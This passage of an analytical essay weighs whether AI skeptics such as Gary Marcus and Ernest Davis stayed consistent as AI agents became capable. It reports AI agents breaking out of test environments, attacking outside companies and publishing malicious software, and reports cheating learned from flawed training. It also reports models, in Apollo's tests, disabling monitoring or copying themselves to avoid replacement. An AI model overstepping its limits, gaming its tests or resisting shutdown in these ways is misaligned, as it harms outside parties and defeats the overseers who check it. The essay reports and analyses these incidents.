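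He made this point by contrasting LLMs with deterministic software such as route planners. He wrote that LLMs were often spectacularly correct and then, unpredictably, "bafflingly wrong".

There is good evidence of that unpredictability. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network and deliberately left its internet access on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. Someone who watched three of those runs, picked at random, would have had an almost even chance of seeing nothing wrong, so a few tests reveal much less about the model than they would about a route planner.

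At Hugging Face, though, nearly all the agents that had already been on the board joined in. They influenced one another, so their 533 decisions were not independent, but a random lapse would not have affected almost all of them. Without randomness, those agents would probably have joined more predictably. Overreach comes from a system's goal and what it will do to achieve it, and a deterministic program can also have a bad goal. A chess program written to capture as many pieces as possible will do so every time, even when that loses the game.

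So "unreliable" covers the Hugging Face attack only if it means something like "does not do what people want". Marcus is right in that broad sense. But an agent can be both unreliable in this way and extremely capable, so he has no grounds for ruling out the other explanation. He already grants that the machines are powerful when he compares them to a bull.

His argument about access is stronger. Anthropic said in a September assessment of four earlier incidents, in which Claude had broken into real systems, that it believed none would have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. The argument is weaker for the Hugging Face incident, because OpenAI had tried to isolate its agents and they obtained access the company had not meant to give them.

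### The case that skill is the danger

One of the three investigators, writing in a personal capacity in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called the attack "a major warning shot" and perhaps the last one people would get. A LessWrong reader was alarmed that agents of "incredible intelligence" had cooperated and deceived to achieve a dull goal like passing a test, without regard for what the people who set it wanted.

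AI systems' existing tendency to cheat became much more harmful as they grew more capable. METR's *June–August 2025 progress report* (2025) found that AI systems cheated on its tests even though they knew this went against users' intentions. In 2025 the cheating mostly produced misleading test scores. A year later, more capable agents with the same tendency broke into another company. The investigators judged that together the agents had achieved things that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have.

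But capability alone would not have caused these incidents, because a skilled agent that stops at the edge of its task does no harm of this kind. Anthropic's September assessment found two faults in Claude, recklessness and a tendency to read evidence in whatever way let it continue. In the worst case, Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public library, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model kept stating that it was in a simulation, despite good evidence that it was not. In July Anthropic largely took such statements at face value, and it later said that it should not have. When researchers replayed parts of the run with clearer evidence that the internet was real, the model behaved much the same and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. One of Anthropic's monitoring programs would have missed the incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that nothing real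 was at stake.

A second Anthropic model, about as capable as Mythos 5, attacked outside systems but stopped once it realised they were real. This is only weak evidence that two equally skilled models can differ in how far they will go, because the model usually carried on when researchers reran the same situation.

An experiment in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives a better clue to where the fault comes from. Companies train agents by rewarding them for success on practice tasks, so if an agent can succeed at a badly designed task by cheating, training rewards the cheating. Anthropic trained a model on 80 real tasks of this kind and then put it into simulated versions of the summer's incidents. The model tended to break out of its simulated test environment and attack simulated outside companies, and it misbehaved more than it had before this training.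 Anthropic doesn't claim that cheating in training is the only cause, but the experiment shows that defective training can make a capable system more dangerous without making it more capable.

This explanation partly supports both sides. Poorly made practice tasks are bad engineering, which Marcus and Davis have complained about for years, but they produce an agent that works hard and skilfully at the wrong thing.

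The incidents also affect some reassurances that other skeptics gave before 2026. LeCun had argued that machines would have no urge to dominate, and nothing in these incidents shows that they have one. Anthropic uses "agentic misalignment" for a model following its own motivation against a user's instructions, but its September assessment found no sign of goals beyond the assigned task. LeCun's premise holds up, but it is much less comforting than he made it sound, because agents with no interest in power broke into Hugging Face to get a passing score on a test. The same applies to Mitchell's point in 2023 that AI systems have no desires of their own.

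Mitchell also relied on society's resilience, and the incident fits that part of her argument better. Hugging Face cut the agents off on July 13, two days after the main attack began, and as far as the investigators could tell, the agents had still not found a general way to fool the scoring program. The incident is harder to reconcile with the view of Narayanan and Kapoor, who trust people to limit how much power AI systems get, because OpenAI had set limits and the agents got past them.

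### Famous proofs and failed tasks

By late 2026 nobody could describe the best AI systems as generally mediocre. In October OpenAI released a computer-checked AI proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, a part of particle physics, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. This is half of a Millennium Prize problem, and the other half was still open in late November. A committee of five outside experts accepted the proof but complained in its report, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026), that the earlier human work behind it had not received proper credit. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also made with AI, followed in November. The hypothesis is a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859.

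Yet on November 18 OpenAI published *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), a report on how its agents performed on its own researchers' work. OpenAI estimated that in October the agents completed, unaided, 46 percent of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours. This was twice the March rate of 23 percent, but the agents still failed at more than half of these fairly short tasks. They succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25 percent of those that involved writing code to serve models to users.

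AI systems can prove famous theorems and still fail at an afternoon's work, partly because a computer can check a formal proof. A system can make a thousand bad attempts at a proof, and the checker will reject them and keep the one that works. Suppose an agent has a 46 percent chance of success on each independent attempt at a task. With four attempts and a reliable check, it would succeed about 91 percent of the time. Without a check, someone has to work out which attempts are correct, and that is slow for much research work.

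Breaking into a computer is more like proving a theorem, because the attacker usually finds out quickly whether an attempt has worked and needs only one success. Agents that fail nearly every time can therefore be formidable attackers when there are enough of them. If 700 agents each have an independent 1 percent chance of finding a way in, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 99.9 percent. Real agents share what they learn, which makes their chances less independent but can also make each agent more effective.

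The same arithmetic makes agents hard to control. If each of 700 agents has a 1 percent chance of breaking the rules, at least one violation is almost certain. A low success rate doesn't protect owners against overreach, because they need every agent to behave and an attack can succeed with just one. The same agents can therefore be both unreliable, as Marcus says, and capable, as the other side says.

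### What would tell the readings apart

If the narrow form of Marcus's reading is right and the trouble is that LLMs are erratic, violations should be scattered across tasks and become rarer as models get better at following instructions. Clear limits should also help a lot. Marcus would add that no LLM will ever become reliable enough.

If the capability reading is right, agents will cross limits they fully understand, succeed more often when they do, and cause more damage each time, even if violations become rarer. If defective training is the main cause, the number of violations should depend on how a company trains a model, and could rise or fall from one version to the next.

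The limited evidence points more to training than to a simple trend of newer models behaving better or worse. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a digest of Anthropic's own tests, reports a failure rate of 0.8 percent for Mythos Preview, down from 25 percent for the older Opus 4.5. But when Anthropic simulated the conditions of its worst incident, Mythos 5, a later model, took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time. Two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so about 30 percent of the time. Anthropic is cautious about these figures because the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that they were in a simulation. It also admitted that it had not seen the problem with Mythos 5 in its pre-release tests.

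A fall from 80 to 30 percent is an improvement, but growing use can offset it, as with chatbots' wrong answers. If each incident does more damage, total harm can rise even while the number of incidents falls, so researchers need to record severity as well as frequency.

They also need to count how often agents had the opportunity to break in. Anthropic found only the four serious break-ins when it searched roughly 481 million transcripts, but in most of those transcripts Claude probably had no internet access and nothing to break into. A more useful rate would compare break-ins with the number of times an agent could have broken in and had some reason to.

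In the most informative experiment, researchers would give several models the same tasks, some solvable and some impossible, with clear limits in half of the runs and vague ones in the rest. In each run, they would record whether the model recognised the limit, whether it crossed it, and how much harm it did. Violations that disappeared when the limits were clear would suggest vague instructions or inconsistency, while violations by models that plainly recognised the limit would suggest overreach. To isolate capability, researchers would have to compare larger and smaller models with the same training. Anthropic has done small parts of this. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, whereas Mythos 5 largely ignored hints that its targets were real, so the two models seem to have needed different remedies.

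METR has asked companies to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the causes of the worst ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. For now the companies hold nearly all the data. OpenAI has deactivated and encrypted the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, and told the investigators that even its own researchers can't use it.

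## Is the later warning consistent with the earlier dismissal?

Before the agents of 2026 proved both capable and unreliable, Marcus's critics had long complained that he contradicted himself by dismissing AI's abilities while warning of its dangers. In a WIRED column in May 2023, the journalist Steven Levy asked why AI was now so formidable that society had to restrain it, when Marcus had said for years that its builders exaggerated what it could do. Marcus told Levy that he still thought LLMs were fairly dumb, but that power and intelligence are different things, and people were suddenly giving LLMs a lot of power.

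### The charge and Marcus's replies

Scott Aaronson had responded that March, in his post about the pause letter, to people who said GPT-4 was dangerous because it was too stupid, not because it was too smart. If so, he argued, GPT-5 should be smarter and therefore safer, and companies should scale up as fast as they can for the sake of safety. He also asked why the signatories couldn't say GPT-4 was too smart if they really thought so. He found the followers of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI who expects superintelligence to kill everyone, at least consistent, since GPT-4 terrified them because they thought it was extremely impressive. Aaronson also doubted that a general fear of misuse could justify a pause, because it would have justified pausing the printing press and the radio too.

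Casey Newton complained in Platformer's *The phony comforts of AI skepticism* that skeptics make people complacent. Someone who hears that AI is overhyped may conclude that it will soon go away, and not prepare for what it could do. Newton accused the skeptics of focusing on AI's failures while engineers improved its best abilities. For example, Marcus had published prompts that GPT-2 and GPT-3 answered badly, and GPT-4 got them all right. Newton admitted that Marcus did not exactly call AI fake, and agreed with him that AI needed a dedicated regulator. So Newton's complaint was mostly about what other people did with Marcus's arguments.

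In *Hard-forked! Casey Newton’s distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism*, Marcus called the choice between fake AI and dangerous AI a false dichotomy. People can make propaganda with a system that is blind to facts, and an army might choose targets with one that hallucinates. He said a person could doubt that scaling LLMs leads to AGI and that the companies will make money, and still think the tools are powerful enough to be dangerous. He suspected that newer models had been trained on the prompts he had published, and said they still failed on slight variations.

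In his best reply, he wrote that he would bet a lot that returns from scaling were diminishing, but "wouldn't bet the entire species on it". He argued that even a 5 percent chance of being wrong was reason to start preparing, partly because a global treaty tends to take a decade. That answers Newton well, since people insure their houses against fires they don't expect. But it also counts against the joke that Marcus and Davis made in 2019 about fourteenth-century traffic accidents, because by the same reasoning a small chance of being wrong justified some preparation then.

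After the summer's incidents, Futrelle (2026) made the charge more bluntly in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, concluding that people should be afraid and regulate aggressively. "Denier" describes Marcus poorly, because by then he had been asking for regulation for more than three years.

### The two arguments side by side

The table compares the low-risk inference with the warning that Marcus began to give in late 2022.

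| Question | Low-risk inference | Later warning |
|---|---|---|
| Does deep learning understand the world? | No | No |
| What follows from that? | Existing machines can't plan or carry out a catastrophe | Existing machines make mistakes that nobody can predict |
| When will machines that understand arrive? | In many decades | Not soon, but governments should prepare in case they do |
| What will people do with weak machines? | Not stated | Use them everywhere, trust them and connect them to other systems |
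| Conclusion | Catastrophe from AI is remote | Serious harm has begun, and catastrophe is possible |

The two arguments are compatible if "catastrophe" in the earlier conclusion means a takeover. A lack of understanding could make a machine both too limited to take over and too erratic to trust with a power grid.

If critics first concluded that AI in general is not dangerous, that conclusion conflicts with their later warning, even though they based both on the claim that deep learning lacks understanding. Anyone who held the broad conclusion in 2019 and endorsed the warning in 2023 had changed their mind and should have said so.

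The narrow reading fits the record better. Davis gave Long separate estimates for autonomous AI and for misuse in the same conversation, and only the one for autonomous AI was low. The psychologist Steven Pinker, whose essays on the subject Davis recommended to Long, still distinguishes AI safety from AI doom in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026).

Marcus's emphasis did change, though. In 2019 he thought people should stop paying attention to robots taking over the world. In March 2023 he wrote that people needed to "stop worrying (just) about" that scenario, and the added "just" implies that it deserved some worry. He added that Hinton's phrase "not inconceivable" applied to some of the long-term scenarios as well as the short-term ones. He described a tweet mentioning a 1 percent chance of disaster as a thought experiment, but insisted that the real figure was not zero. By May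 he was writing, in *AI risks, short-term and long*, that he and Hinton had converged on the view that the risks were serious on both timescales.

So when Marcus said in 2023 that his beliefs had not changed, that was true of his beliefs about LLMs and AGI. But he had changed his mind about how much attention the distant danger deserved, or at least returned to what he had thought in 2014.

### Would a smarter model be safer?

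Aaronson's question deserves a better answer than the distinction between power and intelligence. If stupidity is the problem, why doesn't more intelligence solve it?

One answer is that the harm from errors can rise before it falls, because people rely more on a better model. Suppose, again with invented figures, that three models each give 10,000 answers.

| Wrong answers | Share acted on unchecked | Errors acted on |
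|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 1 percent | 50 |
| 1,000 | 20 percent | 200 |
| 10 | 80 percent | 8 |

A moderately reliable model does the most damage, because hardly anyone trusts the worst model and the best one makes very few mistakes. On this account, "mediocre" accurately describes what Marcus feared in 2023, and GPT-4 could be more dangerous than GPT-2 because it was capable enough for more people to trust it but still made mistakes.

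But the same figures give Aaronson a good argument for scaling once models are past the middle. Marcus can resist it only by denying that LLMs will ever get there or by pointing out that use may grow faster than errors fall, and he has done both. Whether he is right depends on the task, and nobody has measured where the peak lies for most tasks. Newton thought chatbots were indisputably much more honest and helpful in late 2024 than two years earlier, and they have improved a great deal since.

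The harm from misuse, by contrast, keeps growing with capability unless safeguards improve too, because a more capable model is more useful to a swindler. Aaronson asked people to choose between "too stupid" and "too smart", but the same model can be too stupid for a hospital and too smart to leave in the hands of criminals. Marcus could have given that answer, but he has kept choosing one side, and in September 2026 he repeated that the machines' problem was unreliability, not excessive intelligence.

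### The premise nobody stated

To conclude from deep learning's lack of understanding that AI is not dangerous, the skeptics would also have had to assume that people will not widely trust a weak system or give it power. If nobody relies on such a system, its faults do little harm.

None of the skeptics defended the premise that unreliable AI would stay in the laboratory, and some had rejected it. Melanie Mitchell quoted the remark that computers are stupid and have already taken over the world, and Marcus and Davis wrote a chapter about misplaced trust. But Marcus sometimes reasoned as though LLMs, at least, would not leave the laboratory. When Carnegie Council asked him about GPT-3 in November 2021, he advised people to stop putting all their attention on such models. He said he would have cared who had access to them if he thought they were the answer to AI, but he didn't think so, and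 he expected their toxicity never to go away. He was giving advice about research priorities, but a person who expected 100 million people to be using an LLM 14 months later would surely have treated access and toxicity as urgent public questions, even if he doubted that LLMs would lead to general intelligence.

He linked the two positions in March 2023, when he wrote that LLMs had not been much of a problem as a laboratory curiosity but could do more damage once criminals knew about them and companies connected them to the outside world.

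ChatGPT disproved part of the premise almost immediately, because hundreds of millions of people used a system that made things up. In December 2024, Newton cited its 300 million weekly users as proof that AI was real, and that many people could also encounter its errors.

However, people can use a chatbot without fully trusting it. Newton thought most people knew these systems were flawed and adjusted their expectations. The court filings and the experiments with faulty advice show that many people did not adjust enough, but not that most believe whatever a chatbot tells them.

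ChatGPT is weaker evidence about power, because in November 2022 it could only produce text. Companies gave AI systems wide access to other software over the following years, and by 2026 the systems with the most access were very capable. So people first adopted a weak system for tasks where they could check its answers or didn't bother to, and later, as a separate step, gave real power to much stronger systems. A weak system with a lot of power would most clearly disprove the premise, and the false murder tip that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent to the police comes close to being such a case.

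Exaggeration is one reason people trust weak systems. Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026) argues that overstating AI's abilities has encouraged its use in war and health care, and has made people who don't know the technology more likely to accept its mistakes. If that is right, Marcus's years of attacking hype and his later warning are part of the same project, because customers who overrate a machine will trust it too much, and telling them how bad it is helps prevent that.

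This is the best case for Marcus's consistency, but it is incomplete. People also adopted ChatGPT because it was useful, more so than his essays had led readers to expect. The skeptics were wrong about the premise partly because people trusted weak systems, but also because the systems were not as weak as the skeptics thought.

### What Davis said would change his mind

People can usually reinterpret their old statements to fit their new ones. A fairer test is what Davis said in August 2019, when Long asked him what evidence would change his views. According to AI Impacts, he named three developments, any one of which would have counted: startling progress on understanding, systems that inherently turned to malevolence or to their own purposes, and people developing such systems uncontrollably.

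| Davis's condition | By the end of 2023 | By late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Startling progress on understanding | Partly met | Met by most of the signs he named |
| Systems that inherently turn to malevolence or their own purposes | Not met | Not met, though agents have broken rules to reach assigned goals |
| Uncontrolled development | Arguably met | Largely met in the United States, less so in Europe |

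Davis told Long he would be impressed by progress on understanding, such as a program that could answer every question in a set that is easy for people and hard for computers, or one that could read a simple story or watch a film and answer questions about it. In 2023, GPT-4 answered questions about stories well. In February 2024, Google showed its Gemini 1.5 model answering questions about a silent Buster Keaton film. Since then, AI systems have proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for more than a century.

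Marcus's complaint about published examples is reasonable for a handful of prompts, but copying can't explain a new proof. Davis asked for startling progress, not perfection, so AI systems could meet his standard even if mathematics is not common sense and an agent that poses as a witness to a murder lacks some of it. He also thought the prevailing methods were unlikely to make that progress without a major turnaround followed by decades of work. Today's systems add new kinds of training and tools, but deep learning remains their core.

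The evidence is more mixed on whether machines will act on purposes of their own, which Davis called "wildly unlikely". In late 2024 OpenAI published results, quoted by Platformer, from tests of its o1 model by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. When o1 had a goal and reason to think that pursuing it would lead to a shutdown, it tried to disable a monitoring mechanism in 5 percent of cases. When it found memos about its replacement, it tried to copy itself over the new model in 2 percent of cases. Apollo designed these situations to find out whether the model would scheme against its developers, so they reveal little about how it behaves in ordinary use. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to pass their test, and Anthropic found no sign of goals beyond the assigned task in its own cases. Davis's condition has therefore not been met as he worded it, but it was too narrow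 because he did not consider that agents might break rules so stubbornly in pursuit of somebody else's goal.

Davis meant a social failure by "uncontrolled development", and he said the amount of sheer malice among hackers always amazed him. In 2023 companies were racing to release chatbots, and anyone could run a smaller model on a laptop. The evidence that development is uncontrolled is stronger now. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, reports that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on September 8 and wrote that neither it nor OpenAI, his previous employer, was acting responsibly. Days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on companies and countries to "pace" the frontier, and warned that AI could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. Marcus complained that the White House had allowed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which is harder to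 monitor, without public comment. Development is not completely uncontrolled, since a few companies lead it and the European Commission can restrict their models. But Amodei evidently doesn't think his company can slow the race alone, since he asked for outside help.

Davis should therefore now put the chance of a major problem from autonomous AI higher than he did in 2019, when he said it was less than one in a hundred over two centuries. How much higher depends on numbers he never gave. If he thought human-level AI had an even chance of arriving in that time, becoming certain of its arrival would raise his total only to just under 2 percent. If he gave it only a 10 percent chance, he could have put the danger after its arrival at almost 10 percent, and that could be his total now. Both figures assume that his view of the danger after arrival has not changed. It probably should have, since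 he told Long that faster progress would also make the safety problem harder.

### What still doesn't fit

Even if the earlier dismissal concerned only AI takeover, parts of the later warning are hard to reconcile with the claim that AI is dumb.

Misuse such as fraud requires a tool that works, which seems to conflict with calling the tool "dumb". The best reply is that "dumb" can mean either incompetent or lacking in understanding. A chess program beats every human player without knowing what a game is, and an LLM could likewise write a perfect fraudulent email without knowing what money is.

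This reply succeeds, but it weakens the inference that takeover risk is low. That inference depends on a machine without understanding being unable to hack and plan well enough to seize power. If such a machine can be highly competent at fraud, it may be competent enough for this too. Marcus therefore needs an additional argument if he wants to separate competence from understanding when he warns about misuse, yet still treat the lack of understanding as reassurance about takeover. He might argue that takeover needs long, flexible planning in unfamiliar situations, where shallow systems fail most often. That argument was strong in 2019, but it is much weaker now that agents have spent days organising an attack that nobody had asked for.

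The pause letter raises a different problem, because a halt to training larger models does nothing about the flawed ones already in use. Marcus admitted to Levy that he didn't really expect the pause to make a difference. He had signed mainly to stand with other critics of AI, and would have preferred companies to stop deploying new models. His signature was a political act, and people often sign petitions they only half agree with. A halt in training would also have delayed the next wide release, because companies in 2023 released their models soon after training them. His September 2026 proposal to stop giving unreliable systems access to the internet fits his diagnosis far better, because it applies to existing models.

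The warning about biology is the hardest to reconcile with the earlier dismissal. Marcus's September 2026 list of possible catastrophes includes pathogens made with AI, but a model would have to be good at biology to help create a dangerous new pathogen. It is unclear why anyone who thinks LLMs are "never trustworthy" should fear that.

Marcus could answer that the person using the model doesn't need to trust it. A trained biologist can test its suggestions in a laboratory and discard the bad ones. If one suggestion in 50 works, the model is far too unreliable to learn from, but it is still very useful to a criminal with the patience to test each suggestion. Marcus describes LLMs as often spectacularly correct. He could also say that models don't refuse reliably, so they sometimes help people they should turn away.

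Both answers are sound, but neither is enough to defend the claim that the problem is unreliability rather than excessive intelligence. A criminal could do more harm with a model that always gave correct biological advice, and would get no useful help from one that knew no biology, even if it never refused a request. For this danger, at least, Marcus has to accept that capability is a large part of the problem.

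### Why Marcus expects people to survive

Marcus's reasons for dismissing the risk of extinction have changed more than his conclusion has. In 2019, he and Davis stressed how weak AI systems were and argued that stronger ones would have enough common sense to avoid absurd goals. He now also cites human resilience.

Marcus reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, for The Times Literary Supplement in 2025. In *If Anyone Builds It, Does Everybody Die?*, he advised, "Don't panic. Don't dismiss." Summarising the review later, he said that people are too resilient, and too diverse genetically and geographically, for machines to kill them all. He said people would fight back if machines tried to take over, and that some would survive, though there might be casualties.

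In May 2025, Marcus thought AI was vanishingly unlikely to cause human extinction. Two months later, in *Why my p(doom) has risen, dramatically*, he raised his estimate to perhaps 3 percent. (In the field, "p(doom)" means a person's best guess at the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe.) He raised it because of Elon Musk, not because any machine had become more intelligent in a way that worried him. Musk's company xAI had just released Grok 4, a chatbot that the company could not stop from praising Hitler. Musk also planned to build billions of robots, and had said that even if AI turned out badly he would like to be alive to see it. Marcus imagined a powerful and reckless owner accidentally spreading a badly controlled AI, which he said need not be very smart.

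That fits his argument that power matters more than intelligence. But he still took the machines' limits into account, and was somewhat comforted that Grok was hardly smart enough to plan world domination.

On September 10, 2026, in Marcus (2026), *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, he asked readers to suppose that machines want to take over, that they are superintelligent, and that nobody can unplug them. He believes none of this about current machines, though he presumes superintelligence will come eventually. Even if all this were true, he wrote, somebody would have to explain how the machines would kill every last person, and he had never seen a convincing explanation.

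The argument from human resilience is a much stronger defence than the low-risk inference because it doesn't depend on deep learning being shallow. Marcus could accept every advance of the past three years and still keep his estimate low. But while the low-risk inference was meant to show that a takeover is remote, human resilience shows at most that some people would survive one. His argument would hold even if machines took power and only a few million people were left, hiding from them.

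Even the narrow conclusion is open to doubt. Living in many places protects a species less well against an opponent that adapts and has plenty of time than against a single plague or explosion. Passenger pigeons numbered in the billions and ranged over much of North America, yet people wiped them out by hunting and clearing forests, without planning to. Marcus would fairly reply that pigeons couldn't organise a defence, but how much a defence would help depends on how far ahead of humans the machines are, which his argument is supposed to leave aside.

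His estimate looks low beside those of other well-known people. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton has put the chance of extinction at 10 to 20 percent and Musk has put the risk as high as 20 percent. Amodei told Axios there was a 25 percent chance of things going "really, really badly". But these people are not all estimating the same event. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out that some use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or the loss of human control over society. Yann LeCun thinks any estimate is a wild guess, but calls doom a lot less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

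"My p(doom) is low; my p(dystopia) is high," Marcus wrote in September 2026, and he thought dystopia was enough to be deeply worried about. He didn't define dystopia or give a figure for it, but his examples of catastrophe include hacks that destroy critical infrastructure and wars started or escalated by AI-made disinformation. Someone with a broad definition of doom would count some of those outcomes, so Marcus may be closer to Amodei than their figures of 3 percent and 25 percent suggest.

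None of these numbers deserves much weight. The journalist Josh Marshall wrote in Talking Points Memo that people were assigning probabilities to things for which they had no framework. His objection applies to Marcus's 3 percent as well as to the higher figures, so Marcus's reasons are more informative than his number.

### Verdicts on Marcus, Davis and Booch

Marcus's 2023 warning is consistent with his earlier dismissal, although Levy described the two as contradictory. Marcus said in 2014 that a program, however unintelligent, becomes more dangerous as people give it more control, and in 2023 he applied that idea to LLMs. A person can also believe, without contradiction, that a takeover is unlikely and other harms are likely.

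He is guilty of the smaller fault of presenting a change in his advice as no change at all. In 2019 he told people to worry less about distant dangers, and since 2023 he has told them to prepare even for dangers he doubts. He has also never fully accepted that some of the dangers he fears, especially pathogens, come from AI being capable.

His attitude to talk of extinction is still unsettled. On September 9, 2026, he opened his call for a boycott with Evan Hubinger's warning about extinction. The next day he argued that a decade of such talk had mainly made the AI companies richer and more powerful. He can defend quoting Hubinger as evidence of what people inside the companies believe, but his list of the "Doomers'" publicity successes is harder to defend because it includes the pause letter, which he signed.

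Davis is the most consistent of the critics compared here. Before ChatGPT, he distinguished misuse from autonomous AI, gave a probability for one and a rough estimate for the other, and said what would change his mind. At least one of his conditions has since been met. His signing of the pause letter fits these views, whether he signed because of misuse or because there had been startling progress. His estimate of less than one in a hundred is now out of date by his own standard, and it is unclear whether he has revised it.

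Booch's case is the hardest to judge, because he called the fear of superintelligence a distraction and later signed the pause letter without explaining why. He may have signed out of concern about propaganda and jobs, the kind of social problem he had wanted people to focus on. That would be consistent with his earlier view, although he would also have endorsed a letter that raised the fear he had dismissed. Or he may have come to fear superintelligence himself, which would be a reversal, but there was good reason for one. He had expected machines to learn human values as people taught them, and Anthropic has since shown that training on badly designed tasks can teach a model to cheat.
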